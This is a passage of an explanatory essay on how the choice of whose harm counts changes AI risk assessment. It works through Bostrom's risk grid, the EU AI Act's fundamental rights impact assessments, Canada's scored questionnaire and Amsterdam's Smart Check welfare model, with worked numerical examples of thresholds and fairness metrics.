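# How the choice of who is harmed changes AI risk assessment

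## What a unit of harm is and where it enters a risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is a procedure for judging what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the system is safe enough to build, release or keep in use. Companies assess their own models, public agencies assess systems they plan to deploy, and some laws now require them to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and most assessments share this idea of risk.

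That definition does not specify whose harm counts. The unit of harm in an assessment is the person or thing whose harm is counted, which may be an individual, a group, a society, humanity, or future generations. Two assessors can agree on every fact about a system and still reach opposite conclusions if they choose different units, and assessors often don't state which unit they used.

### The steps of an assessment

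The main international standards describe roughly the same process, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out in five stages. An organisation first plans the assessment by fixing its scope and deciding how much risk to accept. It then identifies what could go wrong. Next, it estimates how severe and how likely the consequences of each would be, and compares the estimates with the limit it set. If the risk is too high, the organisation reduces it to an acceptable level, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting use. A threshold is the level of harm or risk at which a rule requires someone to act, report or stop.

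The unit of harm usually enters a risk assessment during planning, before anyone has estimated anything. A hospital assessing an AI system for reading X-rays, for example, could count missed tumours per patient, check whether the system misses more tumours in women than in men, or ask whether radiologists who rely on it will lose their skill over twenty years. Each choice leads the assessors to look for different evidence, and the later stages will leave out any harm that nobody looked for.

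Standards vary in how much they help assessors choose whose harm to count. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which makes it a matter of the organisation's own goals, while the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 ties risk to the probability and severity of harm to people. The engineering standard IEEE 7010 calls for a list of everyone a product affects, directly or indirectly. Its list for self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Listing everyone who might be harmed still leaves open whose harm should be grounds for stopping the product.

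The same holds for the best-known American guidance, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). This voluntary guide from the US standards agency lists individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet as those that AI may harm. Its executive summary mentions future generations only in a borrowed definition of sustainability. Even this broad list depends on politics. NIST is revising the framework after the White House told it, in a July 2025 plan, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These topics largely concern harms to societies, groups and later generations.

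### The five units, with an example of each

An individual is the easiest unit of harm to picture. *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023), a London School of Economics blog article, gives the example of a person facing wrongful prosecution because a facial recognition system is biased. Such a case has a named victim, a date and a loss that a court can put a figure on.

A group is a set of people who share a trait or a situation. Some AI systems try to recognise emotions from faces, voices or text, and *Affective AI Safety* (2026) reports evidence that they misattribute emotional states to entire demographic groups. One misreading may be trivial, but the concern is the cumulative effect on people whose emotions these systems persistently misread across many settings.

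The line between a group and a society is partly a matter of convention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that classifies AI incidents, reserves "society" for a broad regional, national or global population, so it counts students, employees or delivery drivers as a group however many there are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, gives an example of harm to a society in which a sustained campaign of AI-powered disinformation leaves citizens without a shared picture of reality, so that democratic institutions fail.

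The unit of harm is everyone now alive when the harm could reach people almost anywhere. An example is a pandemic from a pathogen that someone engineered with AI assistance. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population, provided recovery remains possible. Laws and companies define "catastrophic" quite differently.

Future generations are everyone who will live later, or who would have lived if things had gone differently. Grey and Segerie give the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced AI to hold power and can never be removed. Most of its victims would be born after it took over.

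There are other possible units of harm besides these five. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, list companies, courts, animals, crops and ecosystems among the entities that can be harmed, along with dead people whose identity or reputation others misuse. They also observe that any classification of harms involves a judgment about whose harm matters. Limiting the list to these five units involves such a judgment too.

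### Harm to the members and harm to the whole

A group or society can be harmed in two ways. Its members may each lose something, in which case the harm to the whole is the sum of their losses. Or the group or society may lose something as a whole that isn't counted among any member's losses.

Societal harm is harm to a shared interest, such as fair elections or the rule of law, that is more than the sum of harms to individuals. Suppose ten million people vote in an election, and a network of AI-run accounts posing as citizens moves enough votes to change a close result. Every voter cast a ballot freely. None lost money, health or the right to vote, and each had only a minute chance of deciding the outcome. An assessor who added up their personal losses would get a total close to zero. Yet the election has lost its integrity, because the result no longer reflects what the voters would have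 chosen without the interference. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) separates the harms of AI into individual, collective and societal harm.

Philosophers disagree about whether a group is anything more than its individual members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* surveys the related debate over whether groups can hold rights. Some hold that an organised body, or even a nation, has interests of its own because it remains the same body as its members come and go. Sceptics answer that groups are only collections of people and that it is a mistake to think they have a welfare of their own. People waiting at a bus stop are a group in name only, and anything that happens to the group happens to the individual people in it.

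Joseph Raz's position lies between the two and is the most useful for risk assessment. On his account, a group can hold a right together when its members share an interest in a public good, that interest is weighty enough to put someone else under a duty, and no single member's interest would be enough alone. The encyclopedia's example is a city full of dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways does not oblige the city to build a network of them, but the interest of all pedestrians together may. Fair elections fit the same pattern. An assessor can therefore count the damage to an election without believing that society itself has feelings. The assessment only has to include what people hold in common, which a form that lists injuries person by person will leave out.

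Bengio and colleagues also define human autonomy and collective autonomy separately, the latter as a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals. Sources disagree about how collective harm relates to individual harms. The LSE article describes collective harm, such as harm to people of one skin colour, as a sum of individual harms, whereas *Affective AI Safety* holds that the harm to misread groups exceeds the sum of the individual errors. A company that has compensated every member of a group has therefore repaired the whole harm according to the LSE article, but only part of it according to *Affective AI Safety*.

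### Threshold, aggregation and priority

The unit of harm affects an assessment's result through the threshold, the way the assessor adds harms together (aggregation), and the order in which risks receive attention (priority).

A medical chatbot has ten million users, and its wrong advice about doses kills 100 of them a year, in separate homes and on separate days. An AI controller runs a dam above a valley of 20,000 people. Each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that it fails and causes a flood that kills 10,000 of them. Expected deaths are the number of deaths an event would cause multiplied by its probability. The dam's expected deaths are 10,000 × 0.000001, or 0.01 a year, while the chatbot's are 100 a year, ten thousand times as many.

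| Unit, and what the assessor measures | Chatbot | Dam controller | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: yearly chance that one exposed person dies | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | Chatbot |
| Group: yearly chance that a community loses half its people | none | 1 in a million | Dam controller |
| Society, adding deaths: expected deaths a year | 100 | 0.01 | Chatbot |
| Society, counting disasters: yearly chance of one event with 1,000 or more deaths | none | 1 in a million | Dam controller |
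| Humanity now alive: chance of killing a tenth of all people | none | none | Neither |
| Future generations: chance of a permanent loss to humanity | none | none | Neither |

The group row depends heavily on which group the assessor picks. Suppose 80 of the chatbot's 100 victims belong to a language minority of 200,000 users, because the system translates their questions badly. Their yearly risk is then 1 in 2,500, forty times the average for all users. The chatbot looks far worse when the minority is the unit, and an assessment that uses only the average will miss this.

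Thresholds differ in what they apply to. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. That limit applies to the aircraft, not to individual passengers. A rule that covers only events with at least 1,000 deaths would never apply to the chatbot, however many years it stayed on the market. It would apply to the dam, but the dam might still pass. If the rule allows such an event once in 100,000 years, a one-in-a-million chance is well within the limit.

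Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a developer must take specific protective measures. These thresholds stand in for estimates of risk, which are hard to produce for a new technology. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not need a figure for expected deaths to trigger these measures. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds show that harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that make it likely. They also find the thresholds poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. A developer that sets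 its thresholds only by dangerous abilities has therefore leaned towards large units of harm, perhaps without meaning to, since unfairly rejecting a job applicant would not cross any of them.

Aggregation is the step where an assessor either combines 100 separate deaths into one number or keeps them as 100 separate events. To calculate expected deaths, the assessor multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. This method doesn't distinguish between people dying together and dying apart, and it treats a certain loss and a remote one as comparable once each is weighted by its probability. Assessors can also fail to add up risk across products. Many frontier developers measure marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to a baseline, often the models already available. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release passes because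 it adds little risk, while the total rises unnoticed.

If a safety team can afford to fix only one of the two products, expected deaths favour fixing the chatbot. It kills 10,000 people over a century, while the dam has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing at all in that time. Expected deaths would be equal only if the dam had a 1-in-100 chance of failing every year. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of its framework, gives a less clear answer. It advises a halt where severe harms are actually occurring, which describes the chatbot, and also where catastrophic risks are present, which may describe the dam. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

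In his 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom points out that an analysis that yields a tiny probability may contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake can be much larger than the probability it reports. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the engineers' model of the dam is badly wrong, and that if it is wrong, the dam has a 1-in-10 chance of failing this year. That alone gives a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and one expected death a year, a hundred times the official figure. The chatbot is still worse by this measure, but by much less.

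### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early attempt to classify risks with different victims in one system. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorted them by scope, meaning how many people are at risk, and intensity, meaning how badly each would be affected. His 2013 article expanded the grid to five levels of scope and three of severity.

| Scope | Who is at risk |
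|---|---|
| Personal | One person |
| Local | A region or a distinct group |
| Global | All of humanity now alive, or a large part of it |
| Trans-generational | Humanity for numerous generations |
| Pan-generational | Humanity over all, or almost all, future generations |

Severity runs from imperceptible (barely noticeable) through endurable (significant harm that does not completely ruin the quality of life) to crushing (death, or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life). The loss of one hair is personal and imperceptible. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and crushing. Probability is a third dimension, which Bostrom does not plot.

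Existential risks are those with pan-generational scope and crushing severity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. Bostrom also includes a civilisation that survives but stagnates permanently, and one that reaches its full technological powers in a hopelessly flawed way. He ranks equally probable risks as more serious as their scope and severity increase.

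He bases this ranking on the explicit assumptions that two similar lives have twice the value of one and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, including when the person does not yet exist. Someone who rejects either assumption can keep the rows and columns and still dispute the ranking. Much of the argument over the value of the future is about whether to accept these assumptions.

The 2002 article also shows how much a verdict can depend on the row. Bostrom writes that a world war fought with conventional weapons would count as endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, but could be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. The grid is less useful for harms that repeat. It puts a fatal car crash in the personal row, although crashes kill people worldwide every year. By the same reading, each of the chatbot's 100 victims falls in the personal row, and the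 flood in the valley ranks one row higher even though it will almost certainly never happen.

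## The rights of individuals: the EU's impact assessment and Canada's scored questionnaire

Two government tools for assessing AI start with harm to individuals. The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. Canada already requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire about systems that make or support administrative decisions. In both, the typical victim is the subject of a decision, such as a loan applicant or a person claiming a benefit. A leading European method rates the effect on each right separately, while the Canadian tool adds every answer into one score.

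### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider of a system, which develops it, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, benefits, credit, policing and border control. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* applies the duty to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. It also covers any deployer, such as a bank or insurer, that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

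Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water and electricity. The AI-run dam described earlier would probably fall under this exemption. The medical chatbot would also need no assessment if people consult it at home, because no public body or public service deploys it. Whether Article 27 requires an assessment therefore depends on who uses the system and for what purpose, not on how many people the system might kill.

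The assessment itself has six required parts. The right-hand column shows what a bank that scores 100,000 loan applicants a year might write.

| Required content | A bank's entry |
|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | The system scores every loan application, and staff decide borderline cases |
| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for three years |
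| (c) The categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, and in particular immigrants and young people with short credit histories |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to those persons or groups | The system attributes someone else's debts to an applicant |
| (e) Human oversight | A loan officer can overrule any refusal |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | A named manager can suspend the system, and applicants can demand a fresh decision |

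Part (c) limits whose harm counts to natural persons and groups. A natural person is a human being, not a company or other legal entity. Article 27 doesn't define "groups", so a deployer could read the word narrowly, as people who have something in common, or broadly, as a body with its own interests. Part (d) limits the risks to those that affect the persons or groups in part (c). A bank that wrote "the system weakens trust in lending" would still have to explain whom this harms.

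The duty applies to the first use of a system. Under the later paragraphs of the article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, must update the information when it goes out of date, and must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer has to abandon the system, so a bank could describe a serious risk, list its safeguards, send in the form and go ahead without breaching this article. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written by ECNL, a European civil-society organisation, with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, goes further than the article. It warns against treating the FRIA as a checklist and says the findings should inform the decision whether to deploy at all.

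The EU postponed the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to fill in, according to its announcement *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission's AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, the Commission plans to offer it as an automated online tool.

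Deployers seem to need help with the EU's impact assessment. For a 2025 report, the EU's rights agency, FRA, interviewed AI providers, deployers and experts in several countries and found that many people in the field do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. The assessment's six parts specify what deployers should describe, but not how to judge whether a risk is small or grave.

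### Mantelero's method: one rating for each right

Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed a method for making that judgment. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out its main elements. In May 2026, the Commission's research directorate issued a longer version, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), as a note for scientists who apply for EU research money. The note states that it "does not constitute official EU guidance", and it creates no duties for banks or public bodies. However, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the note's checklist tells ethics reviewers to ask applicants for an assessment if their proposal lacks one.

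Many organisations already assess their data processing under the EU's data protection law. That assessment should in principle cover all of a person's rights, but Mantelero argues that it rarely does. Rijo reports the note's finding that assessors justify their conclusions in data protection terms and pay limited attention to anything else. A bank might show that it stores applicants' data securely without checking whether it refuses loans to the wrong people. Article 27 lets a deployer build on its data protection assessment, but the FRIA must cover whatever that assessment leaves out.

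The assessor starts with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's binding list of rights, and identifies each right that the system could affect. An annex to the note gives examples under 35 of the Charter's articles. Rijo reports that the examples for consumer protection include AI that scores borrowers or sets premiums for life and health insurance.

For each right, the assessor then judges four factors on a scale of low, medium, high and very high:

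- Probability is the chance that the harm occurs.
- Exposure is the number of people it could reach.
- Gravity is how bad the harm would be for those it reaches.
- Effort is how hard it would be to overcome or reverse the harm.

The assessor combines probability and exposure into likelihood, gravity and effort into severity, and then likelihood and severity into a rating for that right, again on four levels. Each step uses a matrix, a table that gives one result for each pair of levels. An organisation can fill in such a table more or less cautiously. In the invented example below, the result is the midpoint of the two levels, rounded up if it falls between levels.

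| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Medium** | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | High | High | Very high | Very high |

Suppose the bank's system handles names from other alphabets badly. Each year it merges the records of about 200 applicants, nearly all of them immigrants, with those of strangers who have unpaid debts. The bank then refuses to renew these applicants' mortgages, and some of them lose their homes. The bank may also keep every applicant's file longer than it needs to, and some of its refusal letters are vague. Applying the matrix above to three rights gives the following results.

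| | Non-discrimination | Data protection | Consumer protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very high | Medium | Medium |
| Exposure | Low | Very high | Medium |
| *Likelihood* | High | High | Medium |
| Gravity | Very high | Low | Low |
| Effort to reverse | High | Low | Medium |
| *Severity* | Very high | Low | Medium |
| **Rating** | **Very high** | **Medium** | **Medium** |

Mantelero does not turn the ratings into points or average them, so a mild effect on one right cannot compensate for a grave effect on another. If the bank rated the effect on nine rights low and the effect on a tenth, non-discrimination, very high, scoring the levels from 1 to 4 would give an average of 1.3. A manager who saw only that figure would think the system was nearly harmless. With separate ratings, the manager sees that non-discrimination needs attention first.

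The bank would next reduce the risk and rate the right again. Suppose it starts comparing dates of birth before it merges records, so that the probability of a mix-up falls to low. The likelihood is then low too, but the matrix gives a rating of high because losing a home is as severe as before.

Although the method counts individuals, its result can depend on which population the assessor uses to measure exposure. Two hundred people are a small share of 100,000 applicants. But if only 250 applicants have names from another alphabet, 200 of them is a large majority, and an assessor who takes those 250 as the relevant population would rate exposure very high. The likelihood would then be high even after the bank's fix, so the fix would not lower the final rating, which would still be very high.

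Assessing risk without numbers can also hide large differences between systems, such as the chatbot and the dam. Both threaten the right to life, and death is as grave and irreversible as harm gets, so both have very high severity. The chatbot is almost certain to kill someone this year but harms a tiny share of its users. The dam is very unlikely to fail but could flood the whole valley. Under the matrix above, the chatbot has very high probability and low exposure, while the dam has low probability and very high exposure. Both end up rated very high, even though the chatbot's expected deaths are ten thousand times the dam's. If the assessor instead reads probability as the chance that a particular user dies, the chatbot's rating drops to high, below the dam's. A four-level scale works well for spotting a right in serious danger, but it is a poor guide to choosing between two systems that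 both endanger the same right.

Mantelero's approach has had some practical trials in a project he led at the Catalan data protection authority. The project produced a FRIA model in January 2025 and tried it on cases in education, the management of workers, access to healthcare and welfare services. DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025), a project page at Mantelero's own university, concludes that people with the right background can complete a first round of assessment, mitigation and reassessment with limited effort and without a long checklist, though this is the developers' judgment of their own tool. Still, some of the developers would have to use the model themselves. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, the Croatian edition by Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), lists authors from the bank CaixaBank and the town council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat. According to Ara's *The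 Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*, the Basque Country, Croatia, Malta and Brazil have adopted the model.

### Canada's questionnaire: one score for everything

Canada's federal departments instead use a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department has done to reduce the risk. Each answer carries points. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and it must publish the final result.

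The risk questions fall into six areas and can add up to 169 points. The department divides its score by that maximum, and the percentage determines the impact level:

- Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%.
- Level II (moderate) runs from 26% to 50%.
- Level III (high) runs from 51% to 75%.
- Level IV (very high) runs from 76% to 100%.

The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, including the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in decisions. Unlike Article 27, Canada's rules set a fixed point at which a worse result automatically brings stricter duties, but even Level IV does not ban a system.

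Two invented systems show the effect of adding up scores most clearly. System A is a government loan programme with the same name-matching fault as the bank's, and some immigrants lose their homes because of it. System B sorts routine change-of-address requests. It is technically complicated and uses a lot of sensitive data, but its mistakes cause little more than a delayed letter.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | System A | System B |
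|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 8 | 15 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 40 | 8 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 12 | 40 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **75** | **91** |
| **Share of maximum** | | | **44%** | **54%** |
| **Impact level** | | | **II** | **III** |

System B faces the stricter rules although it affects people's rights far less. The "impact" area, which covers rights, equality, health and economic interests, makes up less than a third of the total points, slightly less than the questions about data. A system with the full 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. A system with no impact points and full marks in every other area would score 69%, which is Level III. Real systems would rarely score like either of these, but the weights make it easier to reach a high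 level through the other areas than through impact.

System A's score of 40 points is, if anything, too high. Questions in the impact area average 2.6 points each. A severe harm to one right would raise the answers to perhaps three questions, which would typically add about 8 points, or less than 5% of the maximum. In a right-by-right assessment, the same harm would be rated very high, and nothing else on the form could lower that rating.

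A department may also deduct 15% from its risk score, but only if it earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80%). System B's risk score would then fall from 91 to about 77, or 46%, and the system would drop to Level II. Points for audit trails or privacy measures count towards the 62 whether or not they address the system's worst harm. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing about a harm lowers the total.

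The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed with an older version of the questionnaire, records 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points for a system that helps manage the employment insurance workload. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, and the system was rated Level I, so the department needed no peer review and did not have to notify the public. That may well have been right for this system, but a reader who sees only the low total of 30 can't tell whether it came from many trivial risks or a few serious ones.

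Mantelero criticised the Canadian tool in 2024 for adding everything up in this way. The point values have changed since, but the tool still adds them up. Whether a grave harm to a few people should outweigh small harms to many is a disputed moral question. In a summed score, the choice of weights settles it, and most people who complete the form will never think about that choice.

There is still a fair case for the Canadian design. The score sets the amount of scrutiny, and it makes sense to scrutinise a complicated system with sensitive data even if no one has yet identified a victim. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions, so System A would not go unchecked. Two departments that answer honestly will also get comparable figures, which four-level judgments about gravity cannot guarantee, and the published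 form still contains the individual answers. The main fault is that the total hides a severe harm. Canada could easily fix this by adding a rule that the worst answer about rights or health sets a minimum level for the whole system. System A would then reach Level III or IV however little data it used.

### Harms that no single person suffers

One objection to both tools is that an assessment built on people's rights will miss harm to communities and society. ENNHRI (2025, recommendation 8), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, recommends that the EU's FRIAs address collective and societal-level harms. The worry is the same as in the election example. A deployer that works through the Charter with an individual applicant in mind may find only small harms to each person and report a low risk.

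But Article 27 names groups alongside natural persons, so a deployer that ignores them has not done what the article requires. The Charter also goes well beyond private interests, protecting cultural, religious and linguistic diversity, collective bargaining, the environment and the right to vote. Article 1 of the AI Act describes the Charter's rights as "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Mantelero quotes this passage in the 2026 note as a sign that lawmakers recognised AI's effects on society's key interests. His examples include companion robots in schools, whose suggestions to children could affect freedom of thought and cultural diversity. An assessor who takes the effect on cultural diversity seriously is already counting a collective harm, because no single child can lose cultural diversity.

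The reply is convincing in theory. An assessor could apply it by naming everyone who shares the interest at stake, along the lines of Joseph Raz's account of group rights. For example, an assessment of an AI tool for judges could list everyone who depends on independent courts as an affected group, even if no individual defendant is worse off.

The scope of the duty is a bigger obstacle than its wording. Annex III classes AI meant to influence elections as high-risk, but the likely user is a party or a campaign firm, which is neither a public body nor a provider of public services, so it would not have to carry out a FRIA. The AI-run accounts that swing a close election in the earlier example could therefore operate without anyone assessing their effect on voters' rights, individually or collectively.

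Another difficulty is that each deployer assesses its own use. If twenty banks licensed the same credit model with the same name-matching fault, each would find that it wrongly refuses some immigrants and record a harm that the applicant could escape by going elsewhere. None would record that these people can no longer borrow anywhere, because that harm arises only from the twenty banks' combined refusals. A broader reading of "groups" would not help much, since no single bank has the information. The AI Act's separate rules on systemic risk address some large-scale effects, but they cover the most capable general-purpose models, not credit-scoring systems.

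Canada's questionnaire is broader in one respect, because it covers the rights, health and economic interests of communities as well as individuals, the economic interests of "entities", such as companies, and the sustainability of ecosystems. But those answers are added to the same total as all the others, so harm to a community may not show up in the total, just as harm to 200 borrowers may not.

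The Commission could act on ENNHRI's recommendation without a change to the AI Act, by using the template to ask deployers which shared interests their system might damage and whether other organisations use the same system on the same people. The consultation on the draft runs until 15 January 2027, so both questions could still be added.

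## Groups and communities: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Article 27 requires deployers to name the groups that an AI system may affect, but it does not specify which groups to pick or how to tell whether the system treats one of them worse. The city of Amsterdam had to settle both questions when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Officials tested the model for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports studied the case with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so the city ran tests on that data for them.

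### What Smart Check did

An Amsterdam caseworker normally reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Officials wanted the Smart Check model to do this initial screening instead. They hoped it would lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share finding errors, and projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

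The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, but a model can still treat groups differently if the characteristics it uses are more common in one group than another. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also reproduce the investigators' prejudices. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

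### How a group test works

A group test compares how often a system produces a given result for different groups. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule for hiring in the United States, which compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Suppose a screening program approves 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 42% from another. The ratio is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70, which is below four-fifths, or 0.80. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard such a result as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can still defend the program by showing that it measures something the job requires.

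This threshold applies only to the relative gap between groups' approval rates, not to how high those rates are. A program that approves 6% of one group and 4.2% of another fails by as much as one that approves 60% and 42%, and a program that approves 5% of every group passes.

The assessor also has to decide which rate to compare before applying a group test. Lighthouse Reports calculated four rates for the first version of Smart Check.

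| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

If not being flagged counts as the favourable result, 65.42% of Dutch applicants and 46.96% of non-Dutch applicants receive it. The ratio is 0.72, so the model would fail a four-fifths test. But an assessor who looked only at the last row would conclude that the model was unfair to the Dutch.

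Amsterdam chose the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was reasonable for a city worried about harm to applicants. But the fourth measure equals the second divided by the first, so if the model flags one group more often, the second and fourth measures cannot both be equal across groups. Suppose the model wrongly flags 15% of each group but flags 50% of one and 35% of the other in total. A flag is then wrong 30% of the time in the first group and 43% in the second.

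### The correction and the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

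To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose investigators had labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data as worth investigating. The data scientists could count each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each unlabelled one as 1.25, and do the reverse for Western applicants. Each group would then have a weighted total of 50 labelled and 50 unlabelled cases, and the model would be less likely to associate non-Western applicants with errors.

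The reweighting nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct any other bias, and men remained about as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. The city wrote in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that, on almost all sensitive characteristics, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did.

From June to August 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was again biased, this time in the opposite direction.

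| Comparison | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | More wrong flags for women | 14% more for men | Still more for men | 22% more for women |
| Nationality | More for Dutch | 30% more for non-Dutch | About equal | More for Dutch |

The model also flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

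Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, a gap of 22%. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap that large would appear about one time in twelve. With twice as many wrong flags for each sex, it would appear less than one time in a hundred. A percentage gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people were wrongly flagged. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

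Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. De Koning conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model was not discriminating. This standard was stricter than the American four-fifths test, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The model would have passed that test on wrong flags, since a gap of 22% gives a ratio of 1 ÷ 1.22 = 0.82.

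The decision sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters he found this difficult to accept. If assessors test only the new system, they can reject it for a fault that the old one shares.

### The choice of groups

Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that reweighting by nationality had widened the gap. The city had not checked whether the model was unfair to parents. By choosing which groups to test, it had also chosen whose harm it would correct first.

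Adding parents to the list would not have been enough, because a system can pass a test for every group on the list and still fail people who belong to two of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2018) showed this. For example, a lender might have equal numbers of men and women applicants from each of two ethnicities, and approve only the men of one ethnicity and the women of the other. The approval rate would be 50% for each sex and each ethnicity, even though the lender rejected everyone in the other two groups.

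| Approval rate | Ethnicity A | Ethnicity B | Both ethnicities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Men | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

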